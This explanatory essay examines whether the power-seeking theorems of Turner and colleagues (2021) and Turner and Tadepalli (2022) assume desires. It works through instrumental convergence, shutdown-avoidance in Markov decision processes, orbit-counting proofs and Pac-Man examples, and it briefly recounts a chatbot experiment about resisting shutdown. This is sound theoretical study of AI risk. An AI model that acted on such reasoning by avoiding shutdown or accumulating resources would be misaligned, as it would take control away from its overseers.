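# Parametric retargetability as a desire-free account of power-seeking

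## The charge that power-seeking theorems assume desires

In writing on AI risk, power-seeking means behaviour that keeps or widens a system's ability to bring about outcomes, for instance by avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or leaving options open. Some researchers expect it from advanced AI systems almost regardless of the task, and a few have tried to prove the tendency mathematically. Critics reply that such arguments treat machines as if they wanted things. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem whose general form involves only a decision procedure and parameters that can redirect it, without any reward, utility or desire. Whether the theorem answers the critics depends on what they object to and on how the earlier arguments work.

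### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the idea its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print February 2008). He listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

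His standard illustration is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that lead to shutdown rank very low by its own values, and a capable robot would act to prevent them. By similar reasoning, it would seek resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers, but it does assume that the system picks the actions most likely to accomplish some goal.

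The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed that an artificial agent might place no final value on its own survival. It would still have a reason to survive, since it could usually do more for its goal by continuing to exist.

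Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in that thesis. The first is that power would help to realise many goals, and the second is that many agents would in fact pursue it. He gives the example of money, which would serve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. One can establish the first claim by studying goals and environments, but the second needs some account of how the agent chooses, and critics suspect that assumptions about human psychology have been brought in unnoticed there.

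### The anthropomorphism objection

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the objection in evolutionary terms. Their *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argues that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in primates, it says, because intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and reproduce. But intelligence alone does not produce an urge to dominate, "any more than horns do", and AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct.

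Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats desire as the central issue, arguing that people fear a machine that wants something far more than one that knows a lot. The essay revisits a story that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told as evidence that a chatbot did not want to be shut down. Transcripts of the experiment show that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton replied that no survival instinct is necessary, because a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what people asked of it.

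This answer deals with Zador and LeCun better than with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the essay also quotes. Omohundro and Bostrom both derive self-protection from some other goal, without supposing that machines inherit an instinct. Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may resist. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, although filing one serves many human goals. Mitchell's objection is that relentless pursuit of one goal is a mistaken picture of how intelligence works. A person asked for a cup of coffee, she said, does not start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure that nothing can interfere.

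People on the other side have long used the same coffee example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell and Mitchell can both be right, because Russell's remark is about what would help a system fetch the coffee, while Mitchell's is about what an intelligent system would do about it.

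### Desire, utility and goal-directedness

Someone who complains that an argument "assumes desires" may be objecting to any of three things. A desire, in the ordinary sense, is a mental state directed at how things should be, which helps cause and explain what someone does. It may be a feeling, or just a stored representation of some state of affairs that the system consults when it acts. Some theorists require more. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, holds that a machine could care about its survival only if it had a body that constantly had to maintain itself and might fail to. On his view, survival has to be the basic concern and could not be a subgoal that an agent adopts in order to fetch coffee.

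A utility function only assigns numbers to outcomes. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that says an agent must behave *as if* it maximised expected utility, or be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Because of the "as if", the theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's choices and leaves open what produces it.

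Such a description can also be empty. On the podcast AXRP, Alexander Turner, the lead author of both power-seeking papers discussed here, said that humanity trivially maximises a function that gives 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other. Nobody can use that function to predict anything, because a utility function has predictive content only if something fixes its values before the behaviour is observed. Tarsney uses utility functions to represent an agent's final goals, so he calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption about the agent, and he doubts that the argument from exploitation justifies it.

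Goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour. A goal-directed system reaches the same kind of result from different starting points and despite disturbances. A navigation program does this when it finds a new route after a missed turn, whether or not it wants anything. A falling stone is not goal-directed, because if it lands on a ledge it stays there, even though one could write down a utility function on which it "maximises" its nearness to the ground. A theorem that does not assume felt desires could therefore still assume that the system is goal-directed.

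### The 2021 theorem on optimal policies

The first general power-seeking theorem is about the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It has a finite list of states (the situations an agent can be in), a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy picks an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. The value of a policy from a given state is the average total discounted reward from following it, starting in that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

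The reward function in this theorem only determines which policies count as optimal. No training takes place, whereas in reinforcement learning engineers use reward numbers to adjust a system as it trains.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) gives a small example with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a shutdown state it can never leave, a region on the left, or a region on the right. Each region has an entry state and two other states. The agent can stay forever in either of those two states on the right, but in only one of them on the left, where it can visit the other at most every second step.

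To say which of these states give the agent power, the paper borrows a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V(s, R) for the value of an optimal policy that starts in state s under reward function R. Then

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it begins, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has power 1/2, the mean of a single draw, because the agent has only one place to be. Either of the two lasting states on the right has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws, because the agent can settle in whichever pays more.

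These figures depend on the distribution. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the greatest power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their results for "most" reward functions, a term they define using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all variants formed by swapping rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour one thing over another if, in every orbit, at least as many variants favour the first as favour the second.

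In the shutdown example, policies are ranked by long-run average reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to the other seven, so the optimal policy is to shut down. The orbit contains eight reward functions, one for each state that could carry the 1. In four of them, the 1 is on a state to the left or right that the agent can keep visiting, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown. In another three, it is on the starting state or an entry state, which the agent passes through at most once, so all policies tie. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better than shutting down under four of the eight reward functions and worse under one.

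The general proof uses the same swap. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay for good means shutdown is no longer best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown cannot be a majority. If the agent could stay for good in at least two other states, the opposite tendency, towards shutdown, is impossible.

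The result concerns where such an agent ends up more than the route it takes. An optimal robot tends not to stay forever on one particular spot of floor, but it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is different only because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. Optimal policies also do not always take the option that gives more power. In Turner's example on AXRP, a person can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Spending a moment on an upgrade that adds the last place would increase the person's power, but it would waste time for nearly every destination.

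### Where reward and optimality enter

In this argument, reward represents the agent's goal, which the permutations rearrange, and it also appears in the definition of power. The assumption of optimality links reward to behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe optimal value as the ability to "achieve the goal" R, and they propose optimal policies as a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". A reader who takes both phrases literally will think the argument describes a machine that has a desire and knows perfectly how to satisfy it.

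"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" was not meant to assume desires. It cites LeCun, Zador and Mitchell among those who attribute the worry about power-seeking to anthropomorphism, and it explains the tendency by symmetries in the environment instead. The proof does not require felt desire, since the four-to-one majority comes from counting and would be the same for a lookup table filled in by hand. But the proof does assume that the system behaves optimally for some reward function, which is close to the assumption Mitchell disputes. The paper concedes that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but says its main conclusions should still hold.

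Training widens the gap because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, reward changes a network during training without guaranteeing that the finished system pursues reward in new situations. A theorem about reward functions therefore doesn't establish what trained systems pursue. Their 2022 result replaces the reward function with an arbitrary parameter and drops the requirement of optimality. A particular application could still reintroduce both assumptions, and there are four places to look for them.

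- **Is the parameter a desire?** It may be a utility function, a reward function that engineers use in training, or a bare number. A utility function that the system stores and consults has a fair claim to be a represented desire. A number from 1 to 6 has much less of one.
- **Does the choice of outcomes presuppose goal-directedness?** The analyst decides what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are single actions, the system only has to act. If they are distant destinations, it may have to steer past obstacles to reach them.
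- **Does the definition of power bring reward back?** By the 2021 formula, a state's power is what an optimal agent could achieve from it, averaged over reward functions. A system with no reward function of its own can move into such a state, but calling the move power-seeking still relies on that imagined optimiser.
- **What licenses the step from most settings to likely behaviour?** The vote gives every variant equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and not on permutations of them.

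## Pac-Man with its utilities swapped: the definition and the theorem

Turner and Tadepalli introduce their theorem with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player steers a character through a maze while avoiding ghosts. If the character turns left, a ghost kills it. If it turns right, it can eat either a cherry or an apple. Each of these three outcomes ends the game. Let A be the set containing only death by ghost, and let B be the set containing the cherry and the apple.

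Suppose the decision procedure takes a utility function as its parameter and picks the outcome with the highest utility. If the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the character turns left and dies. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three outcomes.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | How the row arises | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | starting point | ghost |
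| 5 | 10 | 0 | starting point with ghost and cherry swapped | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | starting point with ghost and apple swapped | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | starting point with cherry and apple swapped | ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | fourth row with ghost and cherry swapped | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | fourth row with ghost and apple swapped | apple |

The character survives in four of the six rows. Any three unequal numbers would give the same split, because each row in which the ghost wins is paired with its own two rows in which the character survives, one for each fruit. The general theorem keeps only this pairing from the Pac-Man example.

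### Orbits and retargetable procedures

Let θ be a parameter setting, which in Pac-Man is a list of three utilities. A permutation φ rearranges a fixed number of items, and φ·θ is the setting that results from applying φ to θ. The orbit of θ is the set of all settings that permutations can turn it into, so the table above is one orbit. Orbits are smaller when numbers repeat. Utilities of 10, 0 and 0 have only three distinct arrangements, and 5, 5 and 5 have one. If some settings are not allowed, the orbit includes only the allowed ones.

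The decision procedure enters as a pair of numbers, f(A | θ) and f(B | θ). In Pac-Man they are the probabilities of ending up with the ghost and with a fruit. A setting favours B over A if f(B | θ) is the larger number. The most-settings tendency towards B, with strength n, holds if in every orbit

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

The Pac-Man procedure has this tendency with n = 2, since four is at least twice two. The 2021 theorem on optimal policies used the same definition with n = 1. Ties count for neither side. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a setting that gives B a 51% chance and A a 49% chance counts as much as one that makes B certain.

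A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every setting where the procedure favours A into one where it favours B. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's retargets the procedure from the ghost to the fruits, because if the ghost had the highest number, the cherry has it afterwards. No permutation works in the other direction, because none can move both fruits' numbers onto the ghost. The same swap, for example, turns a setting where the procedure chooses the cherry into one where it chooses the ghost, but if the procedure chose the apple before the swap, it still does afterwards.

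The theorem requires a single permutation that works for all the settings, so being able to redirect a procedure from each setting separately isn't enough. For example, a procedure might choose the ghost in five rows of the table and a fruit only in the sixth. For each of those five rows, some permutation leads to the sixth, so the procedure is redirectable in the everyday sense. But a permutation never sends two different settings to the same place, so no single permutation can send all five rows to the sixth.

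To get strengths above 1, Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability by n permutations. For each orbit, it must be possible to choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are all permissible.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different settings that favour A.

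The Pac-Man procedure meets these conditions with two permutations, the ghost–cherry swap and the ghost–apple swap. Each makes a fruit the best outcome. Any three real numbers form a permissible utility function. The two swaps never produce the same utility function, because the cherry has the highest utility after one and the apple has it after the other.

The condition on permissible settings makes retargetability depend on which settings designers allow as well as on the procedure. Suppose they never give the apple the highest number. That removes the third and sixth rows, leaving two in which the character dies and two in which it eats the cherry. Only the ghost–cherry swap is still available, so n falls from 2 to 1. If the designers also never give the cherry the highest number, the character dies in every remaining row.

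An artificial rule in the paper's appendix shows most clearly why the swaps must give distinct results. Each setting assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the first fruit and the second fruit, in that order. The rule favours A in three settings, (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and B in the other three. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's always turns a setting that favours A into one that favours B, but this doesn't make settings that favour B twice as common, because both swaps produce the same three settings. For example, (1, 3, 2) becomes (3, 1, 2) when the ghost trades with the first fruit, and so does (2, 1, 3) when the ghost trades with the second.

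### The counting proof

Proposition 3.4 in the paper states that a procedure that is simply retargetable from A to B has the most-settings tendency towards B with n = 1. More generally, Theorem 3.6 states that a procedure that is retargetable from A to B by n permutations has this tendency with strength n.

The proof treats each orbit separately. Let a be the number of settings in an orbit that favour A, and b the number that favour B.

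Applying φ₁ to all the settings that favour A gives a collection of exactly a settings, because a permutation can be undone and so keeps different settings different. By the first two conditions, these settings all favour B and belong to the permitted part of the orbit. The same is true for each of φ₂ to φₙ, so there are n collections of a settings each. By the third condition, these collections have no members in common, so together they contain n × a different settings that favour B. Therefore b ≥ na. The argument applies to any orbit, so the inequality holds in all of them.

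In the Pac-Man table, a is 2. The ghost–cherry swap gives the two rows in which the cherry wins, and the ghost–apple swap gives the two in which the apple wins, so b is at least 4. Proposition 3.4 follows as the case with one permutation. The third condition then holds automatically because there is no second permutation to compare, and the definition of simple retargetability already assumes that every rearranged setting is permissible.

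The proof is short because the three conditions amount to n separate pairings between settings that favour A and settings that favour B, and the majority follows directly from these pairings. The hard part in any application is showing that a real procedure meets the conditions.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the share of the orbit in which B does at least as well as A. Let t be the number of ties, so that the orbit has a + b + t members. Since b ≥ na, we have a + b ≥ (n + 1)a, so a is at most (a + b)/(n + 1), and therefore at most (a + b + t)/(n + 1). Settings that favour A thus make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, and B does at least as well as A in the rest, which is at least n/(n + 1). For Pac-Man the bound is two thirds, which matches the four rows out of six exactly.

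The share of arrangements in which B does at least as well as A includes ties, so "at least as well" cannot be replaced with "better". For example, suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, and ties are broken at random. In one arrangement, both fruits have utility 10 and the character survives. In the other two, the ghost ties with a fruit and the character has an even chance of dying. B does at least as well as A in all three arrangements, but strictly better only in the first.

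A share of settings is also different from a probability of behaviour. Suppose an orbit has three settings. In two of them B has a 51% chance and A has 49%, and in the third A is certain. Two permutations turn the third setting into the other two, so the theorem applies with n = 2. If all three settings are equally likely, though, the procedure chooses A 66% of the time. Getting from shares to probabilities also requires an assumption about how likely each setting is, which Theorem 3.6 does not include. Tarsney makes that assumption explicit. He calls a utility function "randomly generated" only if, among other conditions, every assignment of utilities is as likely as each of its permutations. He uses this to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals.

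### What the theorem does not mention

The definition uses only a set of parameter settings, some ways of rearranging them, and two numbers to compare at each setting. It doesn't involve reward, utility, belief or goals. Turner and Tadepalli usually interpret A and B as events in the sense of probability theory, but they remark in a footnote that this isn't required, so the two numbers can measure anything.

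The definition also applies to a pan balance. Suppose the left pan holds one weight and the right pan holds two, chosen from 10 grams, 5 grams and an empty holder that weighs nothing. The parameter is the arrangement of the three, and f is the total load on a pan. Whenever the left pan is heavier, swapping its weight with either of those on the right makes the right pan heavier. The balance is therefore retargetable from left to right by two permutations. The right pan is heavier in four of the six arrangements, and explaining this doesn't require attributing a desire to the balance.

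The theorem therefore contains no reference to mental states. It contains no reference to power either, so the term "power-seeking" in the paper's title needs a further argument to justify it. That argument goes from the theorem to larger sets of outcomes, and from larger sets to power.

### From retargetability to larger sets

Turner and Tadepalli summarise their result as saying that, for most parameter settings, retargetable procedures bring about something in the larger set of outcomes. But the sizes of A and B don't appear in the theorem. Suppose a biased Pac-Man procedure picks the ghost unless the ghost has the lowest of the three numbers, and otherwise picks the better fruit. It chooses a fruit in two rows of the table and death in the other four. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's turns each fruit-choosing row into a death-choosing one, and the four resulting rows are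 all different. This procedure is therefore retargetable by two permutations from the larger set to the smaller one, and by the same theorem it tends towards death.

The size of a set of outcomes matters only if the procedure is even-handed between outcomes. If the ghost and the cherry swap both labels and utilities, an even-handed procedure's choice swaps labels too. The biased procedure fails this test because it treats the ghost differently from a fruit with the same utility. The paper's appendix defines "larger" by counting copies: B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each place A inside B and leave the other copies unchanged. The fruit set contains two copies of death by ghost, one from swapping the ghost with the cherry and one from swapping it with the apple. If B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged, an even-handed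 procedure that depends only on utilities is retargetable by n permutations.

Assuming that a procedure is even-handed is much weaker than assuming that it wants something. A procedure can treat options symmetrically by looking up numbers in a table or by ignoring the options altogether. But even-handedness is still an assumption about how the procedure works, and it doesn't follow from people being able to redirect the procedure.

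### From larger sets to power

Turner and Tadepalli give an informal reason to speak of power in the Pac-Man example. The character can reach the larger set only by staying alive, which keeps its options open. Later in the paper, they return to the formal definition from 2021, under which a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high average optimal value.

This differs from counting outcomes. With the same uniform random rewards as in the shutdown example, death by ghost and eating either fruit each have power 1/2, since all three end the game. The junction on the right has more power, 2/3, because the character can still go to either fruit from there.

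Suppose the starting point instead has three doors, leading directly to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The table of utilities is the same, the procedure still avoids the ghost in four of the six rows, and the theorem still applies. But there is no longer a junction. All three doors lead to states with power 1/2, so the character doesn't gain power by choosing a fruit. The tendency towards the larger set counts as power-seeking only if the environment has a state that leads to that set and keeps its members available, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

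Even with such a junction, counting and averaging can give different answers, as they did for the teleporting traveller. Turner and colleagues give a case in which an agent can go north to a state with power 3/4 or north-east to a state with power 2/3, again with independent uniform rewards. Going north seeks more power, but it is optimal with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east. They explain that the probability of being optimal behaves like a median, which depends on how many reward functions make a route optimal, whereas power is a mean, which also depends on how much there is to gain.

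The two measures agree at a fork if each choice closes off what the other leads to and one side's lasting possibilities include a copy of the other's. Most reward functions then favour the larger side, which also tends to have more power. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. There is one in the original Pac-Man maze but not in the three-door maze.

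### Whose reward is it?

The definition of power averages over reward functions, and whether this brings back the goals that the theorem removed depends on what the average represents. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution of reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", so on their reading the uncertainty belongs to the observer. Thorstad sets out the same model with the same formula, but writes of agents that have credences, or degrees of belief, over possible reward functions. On his reading, the uncertainty belongs to the agent, and the definition would attribute beliefs about reward to it.

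The observer's reading fits the definition better. Computing the junction's power requires the map of the maze and a distribution chosen by the analyst, but no information about what is standing at the junction. The verb "seek" doesn't imply a mental state either. In the 2021 paper, one action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average, so a ball that rolls into the junction has sought power in this sense.

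The Pac-Man choices can also be ranked without reward functions. Tarsney measures power by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can still bring about. A measure meant to predict behaviour without knowing an agent's goals should not depend on those goals, although he notes that in everyday speech power can mean the ability to get what "you desire". One of his definitions therefore gives an option more power than another if its set of available lotteries contains the other's set after some relabelling of outcomes. In the original maze, turning left offers only certain death, while turning right offers the cherry, the apple or any gamble between them. If the ghost is relabelled as the cherry, the lottery on the left falls inside the set on the right, so turning right gives more power. In the three-door maze, each door offers a single lottery, and all three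 give equal power.

For this example, one can combine Tarsney's measure with Theorem 3.6 and argue from retargetability to power without mentioning reward. Tarsney does not combine them, since he removes goals only from the measure of power and his agents still maximise expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem removes goals from the agent, which is an independent change, but their definition of power still uses reward as a yardstick.

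Using reward functions makes the measure of power more complete. Tarsney proves that if agents with random goals would tend to pursue power under some measure, that measure can't rank every pair of options. Turner's formula gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution. Turner and colleagues also compare it with a reward-free measure called empowerment. In a simple deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. It gives two positions the same score if the agent can reach equally many states from each at every step, even when only one position lets the agent choose its intermediate stop and its destination independently. Reward functions distinguish the two positions, because some of them reward a particular combination of stop and destination.

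Turner and colleagues also define a second version of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. They do this because some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Although "knows" sounds mentalistic, it refers here to a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, describing what the system would do if someone set it a given task. Applying this version to a real machine does presuppose that the machine can pursue different tasks when told to, which is close to assuming goal-directedness, but it doesn't assume that the machine has a desire of its own.

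Thorstad's main complaint about this notion of power is that being better placed to achieve a range of goals is not yet power over people, which is what makes power-seeking alarming. An agent that is better placed in this sense may want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The complaint holds on either reading of the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking power in their sense takes it away from others. In Pac-Man, nobody else loses anything when the character reaches the junction. The reward-based measure can therefore avoid the charge of anthropomorphism and still fail to measure the power over people that they fear.

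### Three options that beat each other in a cycle

A reader might still take the most-settings tendency for a kind of preference, as if retargetable procedures on the whole preferred fruit to ghosts. A small example rules this out. Suppose a procedure chooses among options X, Y and Z, and its parameter is one of three settings. Permutations can turn any setting into any other, so the three form a single orbit. The procedure chooses with these probabilities:

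| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/3 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

X is more likely than Y at settings 2 and 3, Y is more likely than Z at settings 1 and 3, and Z is more likely than X at settings 1 and 2. Each comparison holds at two settings and reverses at the third, so the tendency holds with n = 2 for each pair, and the three tendencies form a cycle. The procedure also meets the theorem's conditions for each pair. For instance, Y is more likely than X only at setting 1, and one swap turns setting 1 into setting 2 while another turns it into setting 3.

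If the tendency were a preference, it would be for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. No utility function can represent that, since X's utility would have to be greater than itself. The driver who circled between Memphis, New York and Chicago had preferences of this kind. Here, the procedure ranks Y above Z above X at setting 1, Z above X above Y at setting 2, and X above Y above Z at setting 3. Each ranking is consistent. The cycle appears only when they are tallied, as can happen in an election where every voter's ranking is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle. Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters, and the tendency likewise belongs to the orbit as a whole, not to any one member.

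The tally counts wins but ignores their margins. X beats Y by 1/6 at two settings and loses by 2/6 at the third, so their averages in the last column are equal. Comparing averages across the orbit instead of counting settings would remove the cycle, because a ranking by average can't be circular. The Pac-Man table doesn't have this problem. Its procedure always picks one outcome with certainty, so every win has the same margin, and counting settings gives the same ranking as averaging probabilities.

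Suppose most settings favour some power over shutdown, and most favour more power over some power. The example shows that, for procedures that choose with intermediate probabilities, it does not follow that most settings favour more power over shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove only that such a conclusion follows when one of the comparisons holds at most settings and the others hold at every setting. Separate majorities also do not guarantee a majority for the whole ranking, as Turner and colleagues point out about the shutdown state and the left and right regions in their 2021 example. In the table above, X beats Y at two settings and Y beats Z at two, but the full ranking of X above Y above Z holds at only one.

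## Choosing at random, by a number, or always the same

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their definition with three procedures that have no goals. Each chooses between death by ghost (A) and one of two fruits (B) in Pac-Man. The first ignores its parameter and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3. The second takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter, and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The third always picks A. They count the first two as retargetable from A to B, but not the third.

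### Five settings to one

Permutations can turn any of the six numbers into any other, so the numbered chooser's settings form a single orbit. Only the number 1 favours A. Swapping 1 with 2 gives a setting that favours B, which is enough for simple retargetability. Swapping 1 with 3, 4, 5 or 6 also gives a setting that favours B, and the five swaps lead to five different permissible numbers. The chooser is therefore retargetable by five permutations. By Theorem 3.6, at least five times as many settings favour B as favour A, and in this case the ratio is exactly five to one.

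As with the biased Pac-Man procedure, the sizes of the two sets don't affect the ratio, which would be the same whether B contained one fruit or a thousand. The ratio does depend on how the analyst writes down the parameter. If the analyst records only whether the number is 1, the machine behaves as before, but its parameter now has two settings, yes and no, and the tendency has strength 1.

If the parameter is just a number and the permutations can rearrange the numbers in any way, the theorem's condition holds exactly when its conclusion does. For example, a rule might pick A at 1 and 2, and B at 3 to 6. B has twice as many settings as A, so one permutation can send 1 and 2 to 3 and 4, and another can send them to 5 and 6. The same construction works whenever settings that favour B are at least n times as common as settings that favour A. But anyone who has counted the settings to find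 these permutations already knows the ratio, so they learn nothing new from the theorem.

Three unequal utilities also have six arrangements, but permuting the three outcomes produces only six of the 720 ways to shuffle those arrangements. Suppose a rule picks the ghost when the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0) or (0, 10, 5), and a fruit in the other four arrangements. The only permutations that turn both ghost-choosing arrangements into fruit-choosing ones are the three swaps of two outcomes. Each swap leads to two of the same three arrangements, so the results of any two swaps overlap, and the rule is retargetable by only one permutation. The condition can therefore fail at strength 2 even though the rule picks a fruit in twice as many arrangements as the ghost, because it also depends on how the choice changes when outcomes trade utilities.

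### Retargetable with nothing to change

The random chooser picks a fruit with probability 2/3 and the ghost with probability 1/3, whatever its parameter, so no setting favours A, the ghost. The definition only restricts what happens to settings that favour A, so the random chooser meets it by default. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this for the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If A is moving down and B is the other four actions, a random player picks B with probability 4/5 at every setting, and they call it "(trivially) retargetable".

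A fourth chooser, not among the paper's examples, always picks B. Again no setting favours A, so any permutation meets the definition, even one that leaves every setting where it was. A system can therefore be retargetable in the formal sense even if changing its parameter never changes what it does.

The always-B chooser is the always-A chooser with the names of the two sets exchanged. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a procedure that is not retargetable is therefore retargetable in the other direction, from B to A. A coin flip between the ghost and a single fruit is retargetable in both directions, because it never favours either. It also has the most-settings tendency in both directions, since the number of settings that favour each option is zero, and zero is at least n times zero.

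When no setting favours A, the conditions for n permutations also hold automatically for any n. A comparison with the utility maximiser from the original Pac-Man example shows that the strength of the tendency is then a poor guide to behaviour. The last column weights every setting in the orbit equally.

| Procedure | Settings that favour death | Settings that favour fruit | Largest n, from death to fruit | Average chance of death |
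|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Random chooser | none | all | no limit | 1/3 |
| Numbered chooser | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Always A | all | none | not retargetable | 1 |
| Always B | none | all | no limit | 0 |

The random chooser dies as often as the utility maximiser and twice as often as the numbered chooser. Its tendency towards fruit is still stronger than theirs, because the strength of the tendency doesn't depend on how much more likely fruit is than death.

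One could repair the definition by requiring that at least one setting favour A. The theorem would still be true, and the random chooser, the coin flip and the always-B chooser would no longer qualify, though the numbered chooser still would. But the repair would also exclude a training process that produced systems that resist shutdown under every reward function anyone gave it. This exclusion matters for safety, because engineers would have more reason to worry about that process than about one that produced such systems under most reward functions. The theorem's conclusion is true of the excluded process in the strongest form. Only the word "retargetable" is misleading, since nobody can redirect the process.

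Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses "retargetable" more strictly. It describes an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the square root of two. Changing the target number from 2 to 3 would make it find the square root of three instead, so the program is retargetable in Flint's sense. The always-B chooser is not, because no setting gives it another target. A numbered chooser that reads its number once and then acts isn't either,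 because it can't recover if something disturbs it.

### No desire, and no evidence of agency

A procedure that picks outcomes at random satisfies the formal definition, so the definition does not require desires, preferences or plans. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore fails against the general theorem on this point. But this also means that a system's being retargetable is no reason to think it is an agent. The always-A and always-B choosers are equally simple, but only one satisfies the definition, and which one depends only on which set the analyst called B.

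We can quantify the difference between retargetability and goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it optimises a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, than if we guess at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves uniformly at random scores 0 for every utility function. By this measure, the random player in Montezuma's Revenge has no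 goal-directedness in its first move, although it is retargetable with unlimited strength.

Constant behaviour is harder to classify. A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time, and the formula gives it a score of 0 for seeking cheese. But for a utility function that rewards going right, it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that follows the cheese. A high score like this is easy to get by choosing the utility function after watching the mouse, just as one can define a utility function that humanity's actual history trivially maximises.

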